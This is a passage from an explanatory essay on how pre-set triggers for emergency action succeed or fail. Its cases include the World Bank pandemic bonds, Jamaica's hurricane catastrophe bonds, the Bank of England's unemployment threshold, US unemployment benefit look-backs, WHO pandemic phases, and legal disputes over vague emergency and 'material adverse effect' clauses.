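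An Ebola payout depended on several conditions at once. According to *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the official count of confirmed deaths had to reach 250 to release $45 million, and at least 20 people had to have died in a second country. Strohecker reported for Reuters that a further payment would follow at 750 deaths. Payouts could not begin until 12 weeks after the outbreak started, and a growth condition was meant to show that the outbreak was still getting worse.

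*Global health futures?* quotes a 2017 speech in which Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, told anthropologists that when Ebola struck, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash", but points out that the insurance would pay nothing even at the 249th death.

The next year, an outbreak in the Congolese province of North Kivu tested these conditions. By December 2018 the number of confirmed deaths had passed the level for a first payout, according to Artemis, a trade publication that covers catastrophe bonds. By late July 2019 about 1,700 people had died. But only four had died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border to seek treatment, so the second-country condition was still 16 deaths short and the insurance paid nothing. An outbreak with 230 deaths in the Congo and 20 in Uganda could have triggered a $45 million payout if it was growing fast enough.

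Tacheva and colleagues note that some deaths in Uganda may have gone unrecorded. Madhav and colleagues see a "cruel irony" in triggers that depend on laboratory confirmation, because the countries that most need the money often have the fewest laboratories.

The facility's defenders reply that it worked as designed. Michael Bennett, a senior official in the Bank's capital markets division, told Reuters that the bonds covered cross-border events. Artemis made the same argument, adding that it was hard to write one trigger mechanism for diseases as different as influenza and Ebola. Madhav and colleagues also think critics should have focused more on the choice of event to cover and less on the details of the trigger.

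This is a fair reading of the contract, but it fits poorly with the facility's purpose of stopping large outbreaks from becoming pandemics. Once 20 people have died in a second country, containment in the first has already failed. The border condition therefore held back money when containment could have benefited most from it. The cash window limited the damage by paying $50 million towards the North Kivu response in 2019, slightly more than the first insurance payment would have been. It could do so because people were free to decide that the outbreak warranted the money.

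### The payout for COVID-19

Coronaviruses were also on the list, and this time the outbreak met every condition described in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). There had to be at least 250 cases and, in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, at least 250 deaths. At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of cases, 12 weeks had to have passed, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing exponentially. An independent company, AIR Worldwide, checked the growth condition each week using data from that week and the next.

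| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 0 |
| 24 March 2020 | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Growth condition first holds | 91 |
| 17 April | AIR reports that all the conditions hold | 108 |
| 27 April | Steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | Last of the money has reached its recipients | 274 |

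The $195.84 million was the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150 million in the class of cover that included Ebola, plus one-sixth of the $275 million in the class mainly for influenza.

Whether the payout was late depends on whether one counts cases or countries. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62% of the world total. But Meenan observes in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so there were clear signs much earlier of a severe crisis in many countries. Delay can also be expensive. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the estimated cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. A payment that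 covered the whole response in the first month would have covered about 1% of it four months later.

The trigger also came close to missing COVID-19 altogether. Meenan counts seven payout conditions and says that the growth condition, which tested how quickly poor countries' reported cases were accelerating, could easily have gone unmet if the new cases reported by the WHO had followed a slightly different path. There might then have been no payout even as the pandemic was closing schools and borders around the world.

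### The case for strict conditions

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for up to $425 million of cover, or about 8.4% of the maximum payout per year. Strict conditions helped keep premiums down, because investors charge less when they are less likely to lose money. If looser conditions had doubled the premium for each dollar of cover, the same budget would have bought only about $212 million of cover. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, described this trade-off as a fault, writing that the Bank had to make a payout less likely in order to attract investors (*Nature*, quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*).

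Precise conditions also made it hard for anyone to dispute the payout. Investors put up $320 million for three years and wanted, in Meenan's words, a "watertight" description of how they could lose it. AIR calculated from WHO data whether an outbreak qualified, so neither the investors nor the Bank made that decision. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* calls the facility one of the most transparent schemes of its kind because it published its triggers in full. But Madhav and colleagues say that outsiders could not easily reproduce the growth calculation and that its documentation and data were hard to get.

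These arguments support the death threshold better than the growth condition. Meenan thinks the growth condition probably lowered the premium by ruling out some payouts, but doubts that investors had asked for it. They had never seen such a condition before and would not have missed it, and the extra complexity may have given them a reason to charge more.

In the end, the COVID-19 payout was 1.8 times the premiums the donors had paid, but that was partly luck. According to *Consider inequality*, published before the COVID-19 payout, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. The Bank did not renew the cover when the bonds matured in July 2020.

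A later fund for the same countries has a much looser trigger. The Pandemic Fund (2025), which the World Bank hosts, lets its board consider emergency grants once the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern. In 2026 it approved money for an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa after a declaration on 17 May, allAfrica reported. A declaration doesn't require a fixed number of deaths in a second country. For COVID-19, it came on 30 January 2020, 11 weeks before the bonds' trigger was met. But the WHO did not declare an emergency over North Kivu until July 2019, when the death toll was close to 1,700. A looser trigger can still be met late, because someone has to decide to make the declaration.

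### Two hurricanes and one bond

Jamaica's catastrophe bond has a simpler trigger, and two hurricanes tested it within 16 months. The World Bank (2024) issued the bond to provide $150 million of cover over four hurricane seasons. A grid divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for central pressure, the air pressure at the centre of a storm. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. The bond pays if a storm's track crosses a box while the storm's central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. The payout starts at $45 million, 30% of the total, and rises as the pressure falls.

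Hurricane Beryl was strong enough to trigger Jamaica's catastrophe bond the day before it reached the island, when its central pressure was about 938 millibars (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Beryl Discussion Number 16*, 2024). By the next morning, 3 July 2024, it was about 75 miles from Kingston and had weakened to 954 millibars (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Beryl Advisory Number 20*, 2024). At its closest, its pressure was 959. The bond would pay only if the pressure was low enough inside one of the boxes marked out on a map, each with its own threshold. *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* (Artemis) estimated that the storm had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940. A fund manager quoted by Insurance Journal (2024) counted six, but agreed that the pressure was too high in all of them. The nearest box outside Artemis's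 estimated track had a threshold of 960, so a small shift in the storm's path might have released at least $45 million.

Hurricane Beryl did not trigger Jamaica's catastrophe bond, even though the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. Critics thought the terms favoured investors (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). In *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible CAT bond trigger conditions*, Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) objected that Jamaica was paying $10.5 million a year for a bond with "hard and specific" conditions. They wanted the World Bank to add softer triggers, such as a declared state of emergency. George Richardson, a World Bank official, replied that bonds that paid out more often would be less attractive to investors (Bretton Woods Project, 2024).

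Jamaica's Ministry of Finance (2024) did not treat the lack of a payout as a failure. The bond was for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and Beryl's centre had passed 45 miles south of Kingston. Damage was serious in some areas, but in much of the capital "the ackees and mangoes remain on the trees". For lesser storms the government had reserve funds, a line of credit and a separate policy with a regional insurer, which was expected to pay about $26.6 million for Beryl. Artemis reported in *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout* that Meenan judged these gave Jamaica access to enough money without the bond.

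On 28 October 2025, Hurricane Melissa made landfall in southwestern Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center first estimated its central pressure there at 892 millibars and later revised the figure to 897, according to The Weather Network's *305 km/h*. Both estimates were more than 40 millibars below the thresholds Beryl had failed to reach. The storm killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused about $8.8 billion in losses there, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Nine days after landfall, the calculation agent confirmed that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. The regional insurer paid nearly $92 million more, according to the World Bank (2025). Although the trigger worked, the two payments together covered less than 3% of the losses.

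Nobody had changed the trigger between the two storms. The bond was never meant to pay for most hurricanes, so the lack of a payout in the summer of 2024, despite a devastated coast, did not show that the trigger was badly written. Ahmed and Rambarran count 23 hurricanes that hit Jamaica between 1950 and 2023, or about one every three years. The chance of a payout was 2.34% a year, according to Artemis, or about once in 43 years. On those figures, the bond would pay for roughly one damaging hurricane in 13, and usually not for a storm like Beryl.

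A miss is much better evidence of a bad trigger if a worse event of the same kind would also have failed to meet the condition. A stronger Beryl on the same track would have triggered the bond, but an outbreak in North Kivu, however deadly, would not have triggered the pandemic insurance unless enough people died in another country. Beryl fell short on a scale that roughly follows damage, while the Congolese outbreak failed a condition about where people died.

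Jamaica seems to have paid a slightly lower rate for a broader trigger in its next bond. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the bond provides $200 million of cover with a 3.86% chance of a payout each year, and investors receive a margin of 6.75%. The 2024 bond had a lower chance of paying out and a margin of about 7%. The rate may have fallen because 25 investors took part, up from 15. The comparison between the bonds is rough because a different company modelled the risk in 2026.

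Even so, the country is paying far more than it can expect to get back. It paid about $4.70 for each dollar of expected payout in 2024, and about $2.70 in 2026. That can be worthwhile for a disaster on the scale of Melissa, which would overwhelm the government's reserves, but it is a poor way to pay for storms the reserves can handle. This is the best argument against loosening the trigger to cover those storms.

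### Conditions taken from the last disaster

The pandemic insurance did not pay out for North Kivu partly because its drafters had West Africa in mind. The 2014 epidemic had spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, so requiring spread to a second country would not have blocked a payout there. When the bonds went on sale, Bennett said that they could have mobilized $100 million early in that epidemic, according to a Reuters report summarized in *NEWS*. Madhav and colleagues call designing for the latest event "recency bias". The facility's condition on spread was too narrow, but they credit it with avoiding the bias in its list of diseases, which included some, such as Rift Valley fever, that had never caused a large international emergency.

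Testing a draft trigger against past disasters can hide this problem. The last disaster would have met any condition based on its own details, so adding one looks harmless. The trigger fails only when the next disaster lacks that detail. The drafters may have had good reasons for omitting other possibilities, given the cost of covering each one, but here they went to the effort of adding a condition that narrowed the cover.

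Removing a condition can cause other problems, depending on what the condition excluded. Without the second-country condition, the facility might have paid for ordinary bad years of Lassa fever, which is endemic in parts of West Africa. A 2018 outbreak in Nigeria was serious enough for the facility to begin formal monitoring. A wait shorter than 12 weeks would have brought money sooner, but early case counts are volatile, so bad data would have triggered some payouts. Without a growth condition, money can arrive when an outbreak is already over. Madhav and colleagues imagine a trigger set at 20 deaths from Nipah virus, in an outbreak where the twentieth person to die is also the last person infected.

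The four-condition example shows how far it is worth loosening a trigger. Suppose there are 10 real emergencies and 500 harmless outbreaks and, as before, each condition holds in 80% of the emergencies and 20% of the harmless outbreaks. As in the earlier threshold calculation, acting in an emergency gains 200 and a false trigger wastes 10.

| Conditions joined | Emergencies caught | False triggers | Net gain |
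|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 811 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4 | 984 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 20 | 1,080 |
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 600 |

Removing a condition lets the trigger catch between one and two more emergencies but multiplies the number of false triggers by five. Removing two conditions is worthwhile here, but removing a third loses more than it gains. If a false trigger wasted 50 instead of 10, the drafters should keep three conditions. At 100, they should keep all four, even though the trigger would then miss most emergencies.

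## Triggers built on the wrong forecast

Even a clearly worded trigger with a proxy that anyone can measure accurately can fire at the wrong time if the relationship between the proxy and the danger changes. This is scenario misspecification, where the drafters wrote the condition for a forecast whose structure turned out to be wrong.

### How a changed link moves the trigger

Suppose the drafters believe that

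proxy = a + b × danger.

Here a is the reading when there is no danger, and b is how much the reading rises with each unit of danger. Say the danger runs from 0 to 100, and the drafters want to act at 50. They estimate that a is 20 and b is 1, so they set the threshold at 20 + 50 = 70. If a or b later changes but the threshold stays at 70, the trigger fires when the danger reaches (70 − a)/b.

| What changes | Danger when the proxy reaches 70 | Result |
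|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | As intended |
| a rises to 40 | 30 | Too early |
| a falls to 0 | 70 | Too late |
| b rises to 2 | 25 | Too early |
| b falls to 0.6 | 83 | Too late |
| b falls to 0.4 | Cannot happen, because the proxy never exceeds 60 | Never |

For some proxies, b is negative. The reading falls as the danger grows, and the trigger fires when it drops to the threshold.

Ordinary measurement error varies from one event to the next, so some of it cancels out over many events. A changed link pushes every reading the same way, and a more accurate instrument doesn't help. Lowering the threshold as a buffer may not help either. If b is 0.4, a trigger with a threshold of 60 would still not fire until the danger reached its maximum of 100. If a had risen to 40, the buffer would make things worse, because the trigger would fire at a danger of 20 instead of 30.

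The link between what a trigger measures and what it is meant to detect often changes gradually while the trigger's wording stays the same. For example, AI developers need less and less computing to train a model of a given ability, so models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013, with the Bank of England's interest rate at 0.5%, its Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The committee used unemployment as a proxy for slack, meaning the economy's spare workers and business capacity. Once that slack was used up, cheap borrowing could push up inflation.

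The unemployment rate was a good proxy for slack in most respects. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the figures come out monthly, change little on revision and are easy for the public to understand. Sampling error was only about 0.3 percentage points either way, while direct estimates of slack were much less certain.

The weak point was the link between unemployment and slack in the labour market. Bank staff measured slack as the gap between actual unemployment and its medium-term "equilibrium" rate, below which wage pressure would build. They put that rate at around 6.5%. The committee set the threshold at 7% because interest rates take time to work, and it wanted to reconsider them before unemployment fell to 6.5%. If the true equilibrium rate was 5.5%, there would be 1.5 points of slack left at the threshold instead of 0.5, and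 if it was 7.5%, inflationary pressure would already be building. The Bank admitted that its estimate was very uncertain.

The Bank of England also expected a long wait. Its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave unemployment an equal chance of reaching 7% before or after the forecast ended in the third quarter of 2016. The fall would take about 750,000 more jobs, according to City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. Unemployment dropped below 7% in February 2014, after about six months instead of about three years, according to the Bank's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014).

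Weak productivity was a large part of the reason. If output grows by 3% a year and output per hour by 2%, employers need about 1% more hours of work. Suppose the labour force grows by 0.7% a year and everyone works the same hours as before. Employment then gains only 0.3% a year on the labour force, and unemployment takes nearly three years to fall from 7.8% to 7%. If productivity doesn't grow at all, employment gains 2.3% a year and the same fall takes less than five months. (The growth rates are invented, but the two unemployment rates are the real ones.)

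Faster growth helped too. In February 2014 the Bank raised its growth forecast for that year from 2.8% to 3.4%, and Governor Mark Carney conceded that the economy had been stronger than expected (COVER's *BoE says rates on hold 'for some time'*). In the invented example, an extra 0.6 points of growth would cut the three-year wait to about one year, even if productivity still grew by 2%.

The Bank had considered that productivity might stay weak. In an August 2013 letter, Carney called the threshold "robust" to uncertainty about productivity. If productivity recovered, unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer. If it didn't, unemployment would fall quickly and the committee would consider raising rates sooner, because companies would be running out of spare capacity.

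The second case is roughly what happened, but the committee did not conclude it was time to raise rates. Inflation had fallen back to the 2% target from 2.9% the previous June. The committee judged that spare capacity remained, concentrated in the labour market, according to the overview of its February report reproduced in beSpacific's *Bank of England* (2014). The threshold may have been robust to uncertainty about productivity, but not to uncertainty about how much labour-market slack would remain at 7% unemployment.

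The Bank had some reason for confidence, because after the recessions of 1980–81 and 1990–91, unemployment began to fall only once companies had used up most of their spare capacity. Testing the threshold on past recoveries might therefore not have exposed the problem. The link between unemployment and companies' spare capacity even seems to have held again, since companies were working at around normal capacity by May 2014 and the remaining slack was among workers.

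### What replaced the threshold

The new guidance of February 2014 relied on the committee's estimate that spare capacity was 1% to 1.5% of GDP. The committee wanted to reduce this further before raising rates, and then to raise them only gradually, to a level well below the average before the financial crisis. Six months earlier, it had preferred to use unemployment, partly because estimates of spare capacity were so uncertain. Spare capacity was closer to what the committee cared about, but outsiders could not easily check the estimate. The OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, gave a similar figure of about 1.5% in *Spare capacity in the February 2014 Inflation Report*, but warned that the two bodies were measuring different things.

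Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts said the policy had become confusing. Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, described the change as a return from a conditional commitment to the Bank's older style of judging the economy as it went along.

The original guidance included safeguards, which the Bank called "knockouts". The promise to hold rates would lapse if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, if the public's expectations of inflation moved away from the target, or if low rates threatened financial stability. All three protected against keeping rates low for too long, but none would have extended the promise if unemployment fell to 7% while the economy still had plenty of slack, which is what happened.

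The Bank acknowledged a further weakness in the inflation knockout. The committee's inflation forecast was meant to catch errors in the threshold, but both depended on the committee's estimate of slack. A safeguard is much less useful when it relies on the same assumption as the trigger, because if the assumption is wrong, both will be wrong. The committee therefore also watched other people's expectations of inflation.

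The US Federal Reserve had tried a similar threshold first. In December 2012 it stopped naming "mid-2015" as the likely time for its first rate rise and said it expected to keep rates near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5%, its inflation forecast was no more than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations stayed steady (Beckner). Ben Bernanke, its chairman, said the Fed would consider raising rates once unemployment reached 6.5% (The Washington Times, 2012). Jeffrey Lacker, the only member to vote against the decision, objected partly to how the statement described the conditions for low rates (Federal Reserve, 2012).

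Replacing the date with an unemployment threshold meant the Fed no longer had to predict when the economy would recover, but it still had to predict what 6.5% unemployment would mean once the rate fell that far. By February 2014 the Fed had also changed its guidance as jobs grew faster than expected, according to a market commentary, *Inflation Report Shifts UK Monetary Policy Away From Jobs* (2014).

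### Unemployment benefits that switched off in a long slump

A US programme called Extended Benefits gives extra weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits. States switch it on and off according to their unemployment rates. Under one of its tests, a high rate was not enough. The average for the latest three months also had to be at least 110% of the rate for the same three months in one or both of the previous two years, as the Department of Labor explained to the states. In other words,

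current rate ≥ 1.1 × the lower of the rates one and two years earlier.

The drafters assumed that unemployment rises during an emergency. That is reasonable for a short recession, and it keeps a state with constantly high unemployment from paying emergency benefits permanently. But suppose a state's rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there. For the first two years, the state needs a rate of only 5.5% to pass. In the third year, both comparison years are at 10%, so it needs 11%. The benefits stop even though just as many people are out of work, and more of them have probably been out of work for a long time.

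In the formula, the danger is the current unemployment rate and the proxy is that rate divided by the earlier one, so a is zero and b is 1 divided by the earlier rate. When the earlier rate doubles from 5% to 10%, b halves, and current unemployment has to be twice as high to reach the same threshold. A long slump therefore changes the link between danger and proxy without any new technology or change in behaviour, and the trigger becomes hardest to satisfy when the slump has lasted longest.

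By late 2010 states were about to fail the test, which compared the current unemployment rate with the rates of the previous two years. On 17 December the president signed a law that let states use the previous three years instead, by applying the formula "as if the word 'two' were 'three'" (Congressional Research Service, *Unemployment Insurance*, 2011). The same law extended full federal funding of the benefits into January 2012, so a state that failed the test would have lost benefits that the federal government was paying for.

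*Extending Unemployment Compensation* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) dates the start of the recession to December 2007, so the third year of the look-back reached just far enough to find lower unemployment. In the example, the longer look-back would keep benefits on for a third year but not a fourth. Congress had still assumed that slumps are short, but allowed one more year. The option was due to end on 31 December 2011, and in February 2012 Congress extended the programme's temporary provisions again, as Oates told state agencies in *Extension and Modification of Emergency Unemployment Compensation, 2008 (EUC08)*.

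### Pandemic phases planned around a deadlier virus

The World Health Organization's 2009 guidance divided the approach of an influenza pandemic into six phases. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6, the pandemic itself, also required them in another region. The definition did not include how ill the virus made people.

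Most of the planning behind the phases was for a pandemic of H5N1 avian flu. That virus had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. If a virus that deadly began to spread easily, nobody would need a separate test of severity. The H1N1 virus that appeared in April 2009 spread quickly, but the great majority of patients did not need hospital treatment.

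If the danger is the number of deaths, and the proxy is how far the virus has spread, b is the number of infections for each death. Suppose planners expect a virus to kill one infected person in 100 and want to act at a million infections, by which time 10,000 people will die. If the virus kills one in 5,000 instead, the same million infections lead to 200 deaths. The planners have counted the infections correctly, but b is 50 times higher than they assumed, so they act at one-fiftieth of the danger they had in mind. (These figures are only illustrative.)

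In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an independent committee that reviewed the response found that the phases had more stages than there were different responses, and that they were better suited to planning than to running a response. An earlier internal review of 119 national plans found that 68% were built around WHO's phases. Some countries started acting when the global phase rose, although they had no cases. Countries hit early thought WHO declared the phases too late, while some hit later thought it declared them too early.

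The plans were wrong about speed as well as severity. Phase 4 was supposed to prompt "rapid containment", an attempt to stop the virus at its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine. On 27 April 2009 WHO's director-general said containment was not feasible because the virus had spread too widely. WHO moved to Phase 5 two days later and to Phase 6 on 11 June. The phases were therefore too late for containment and, judged by what followed, too early for the emergency planners had expected.

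Declaring Phase 6 would activate some governments' advance contracts for vaccine. Critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich the manufacturers. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until spread in several regions was undeniable. Some countries ended up with unused vaccine, partly because most people needed one dose instead of the expected two.

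Governments had to order vaccine well before the severity of the pandemic was clear, so it would be unfair to judge the response only by how mild the pandemic turned out to be. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That August, a US presidential advisory council described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times the later estimates. If being caught without vaccine would do far more harm than a wasted order, ordering was worthwhile even if a severe pandemic was unlikely.

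But the phases did not reflect that reasoning. WHO would have reached Phase 6 on the same evidence of spread even if everyone had known the virus was mild. WHO left severity out deliberately. It had discussed a severity index in 2008, and the United States already had one with five levels, but WHO decided that severity would vary too much between countries and that early data would be too poor. The WHO review accepted that severity was hard to measure. It recommended continuing to define a pandemic by its spread, assessing severity separately from a "basket of indicators", and perhaps reducing the phases to three. Separate assessments would stop people from treating wide spread as proof of severity, but officials would have to weigh both before acting.

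### Whether overriding a trigger makes its errors harmless

A defender of these triggers could argue that they did little harm because officials overrode them. The Bank of England kept rates at 0.5% after unemployment passed the threshold. Congress changed the look-back. On the day it declared Phase 6, WHO told the public that the pandemic was moderate in severity, and it advised countries throughout the pandemic not to close their borders.

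The reply is strongest for the Bank, which had said from the start that 7% was a "threshold" and not a "trigger". Reaching it would only make the committee reconsider. Carney later called it a "way station" (City AM's *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*). Such a threshold can be useful because it makes a committee explain itself at a set point. But if the reply is right, the trigger did not decide the matter. People made a fresh judgement on the merits, which pre-authorization is meant to make unnecessary.

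They also had time to make it. The Bank's committee met every month and could see unemployment approaching 7%. The look-back took about two years to catch up with the slump, which gave Congress plenty of warning. In Bangladesh, by contrast, flood alerts released relief money in 16 minutes, too fast for anyone to check whether the forecasts still predicted damage as well as they used to.

Overriding a missed trigger is usually harder than overriding a false one. If a condition only permits an action, an official can respond to a false trigger by doing nothing. After a missed trigger, the official needs a power that nobody has granted. A state official who saw unemployment stuck at 10% could not keep Extended Benefits going. Congress had to allow a longer look-back, and the state then had to adopt it in its own law.

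Sometimes an override does not reach everyone who relies on the trigger. WHO could describe the pandemic as moderate, but that did not change the vaccine contracts that others had tied to Phase 6, and WHO could not rewrite them.

Even a successful override can make a trigger less useful. The Bank had adopted its guidance partly to reduce uncertainty about interest rates, so that businesses and households would not worry too much about early rises. By February 2014 it had to tell them that the threshold they had been watching no longer showed when rates might go up. Doing so probably avoided a worse mistake, but anyone who had planned around the threshold had to plan again using an estimate of spare capacity that they could not check.

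## Triggers too vague to bind

Officials could override those triggers because they were free to judge the situation afresh. Drafters can also write that freedom into the condition itself, by authorizing action in an "emergency" or against a "serious threat" and leaving someone to decide later what the words cover. Such a condition depends very little on forecasts, so it is unlikely to rest on a wrong one. But people with the same facts can disagree about whether it is met, and then the outcome depends on who decides.

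### Whether anyone can define an emergency in advance

In *Federalist* No. 23 (1787), Alexander Hamilton argued that the new US Constitution should not limit the federal government's powers of defence, such as raising armies and building fleets. He thought it "impossible to foresee or define the extent and variety of national exigencies", so any limit might one day stop the government from doing what the country needed to survive. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, started from almost the same premise in *Political Theology* (1922). He wrote that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out how to end it, so the most a constitution can do is indicate who may act.

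Hamilton wanted to give the open-ended power to a government with an elected legislature, and in *Federalist* No. 26 he pointed out that Congress could not fund an army for more than two years without voting on it again. Schmitt concluded instead that the true sovereign is whoever decides that an exception exists, and that this person can suspend the law to save the state. He saw the checks that liberal constitutions place on emergency power mostly as a way to avoid acknowledging who the sovereign is.

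Their shared premise is correct, for the same reasons that no list of contingencies is complete, but both of them concluded too much from it. Drafters can define some emergencies, as the cholera trigger in the DR Congo does, and use open wording only for the rest. They can also limit an emergency power without knowing what the emergency will be. Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority vote, and any later one needs 60%. The courts can also rule on whether the declaration was valid.

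Schmitt would object that somebody will ignore these limits in a truly extreme case. That may be so, but the same objection applies to every law, and most emergencies are far less extreme than the case he had in mind.

### What open wording saves and what it costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two ways to word a law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on unsafe speed, leaves somebody to work out the content afterwards. Rules cost more to write because the drafters have to do the research first, and standards cost more to apply because people have to do some of that research every time.

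Suppose a rule costs $1,000 to write and $5 each time it is applied, while a standard costs $100 to write and $50 each time. The rule is cheaper overall after 20 uses. But if the events are so varied that they need 50 separate rules, writing them costs $50,000, and they become cheaper than the standard only after about 1,100 uses. Rules are therefore cheaper when events are frequent and similar, but emergencies are usually rare and varied, which makes standards cheaper for them.

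Kaplow counts a law as used when people work out what it requires before they act, as well as when courts apply it. A regulator might never use a power to halt a dangerous AI model, but every developer would have to consider the condition for using it before each release. A vague standard may therefore take a lot of work to apply overall, even if emergencies are rare.

A more serious problem with standards is that the saving comes from postponing the hard thinking, which in an emergency means doing it when there is little time. A judge can take weeks to decide whether a driver's speed was unsafe, but an official may have only hours to decide whether an AI model is a "serious threat", under pressure from the developer's lawyers. Advance authorization is supposed to avoid this situation. In the example, if arguing over the standard during one emergency causes losses of more than 855, the rule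 is cheaper even if it is used only once.

However, a rule that doesn't cover the event is quick to apply but gives the wrong answer, and a slow decision under pressure may then be better than no authority to act. This is a reason to keep an open clause for surprises, though a poor reason to leave foreseeable cases undefined.

### How courts read open wording in contracts

Merger contracts have produced many cases on vague triggers. Months can pass between signing and completion, so the buyer usually has the right to withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". The parties rarely set a numerical threshold for that effect.

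In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether a "material adverse effect" had occurred. The German healthcare group Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization then fell by 55% in a year. Delaware judges had long held that the damage had to matter over years rather than months. Before then, no Delaware court had released a buyer from a merger on this ground.

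Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found Akorn's decline material because it had lasted a full year with no sign of ending and came mainly from the company's own problems. He also found that Akorn's unreliable laboratory data would cost about $900 million to fix, or 21% of the company's value in the deal, which he considered material too. But he warned against treating any percentage as a fixed cutoff.

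Courts can clarify a vague term in this way. Lawyers now know more about what counts as a material adverse effect than they did in 2017, and the term has become a little more like a rule. But that took a long series of disputes, and emergency powers may produce very few. Litigation is also slow. Fresenius terminated the deal in April 2018, and even with an expedited trial, the court didn't rule until October. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in December.

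In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), the court had to decide whether open wording covered an event that the contract did not name. The seller had agreed in 2019 to sell 15 American luxury hotels for $5.8 billion, and COVID-19 emptied them before the sale could close. The contract's definition of a material adverse effect excluded damage from "natural disasters or calamities". The buyer argued that this did not cover pandemics, since the parties could have listed them and had not. Vice Chancellor Laster held that a pandemic was a calamity in the ordinary sense of the word, a state of great distress or misfortune. The buyer therefore could not withdraw on this ground, however badly the hotels had suffered.

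The buyer won anyway, because the seller had also promised to run the business "consistent with past practice". The seller had closed two hotels, cut services at others, and laid off or furloughed thousands of staff. These may have been sensible responses to the pandemic, but they clearly departed from past practice, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on that ground in 2021. The drafters probably did not foresee that a general word would cover an event nobody had named, or that a promise with a definite benchmark would apply to the same event and decide the case.

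Albert Choi and George Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that parties may be right to accept this uncertainty, because the cost of litigation can discourage weak claims. Suppose a lawsuit costs the buyer 10 and winning is worth 20. If the target has really suffered lasting damage, the buyer has an 80% chance of winning, so suing gains an expected 6. If the buyer merely regrets the price, the chance is 30% and suing loses an expected 4. The buyer sues only when the damage is real. A precise trigger, such as a 20% fall in quarterly earnings, would be cheaper to prove but would also let the buyer out after one bad quarter. (The numbers are invented.)

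The argument holds only if the person who uses the vague term bears the losses from a bad claim. An official who declares a needless emergency does not personally pay the legal costs, and if the official waits too long, the public bears the loss.

### The threat that a president has to find

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 contains one of the clearest examples of an open trigger in public law. It lets the US president block transactions, freeze assets and restrict trade to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the president must declare a national emergency over it. Congress did not define what makes a threat unusual or extraordinary.

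The president makes that finding, and courts have been very reluctant to question it. The first emergency under the act, declared over Iran in November 1979, was still in force more than 45 years later. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president, who benefits from the power, renews it. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court held such provisions unconstitutional in 1983, Congress had to use a resolution that the president can veto.

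In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the US trade deficit, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, because the president's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax imports. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress would have to be clear if it meant to delegate a power of such economic importance.

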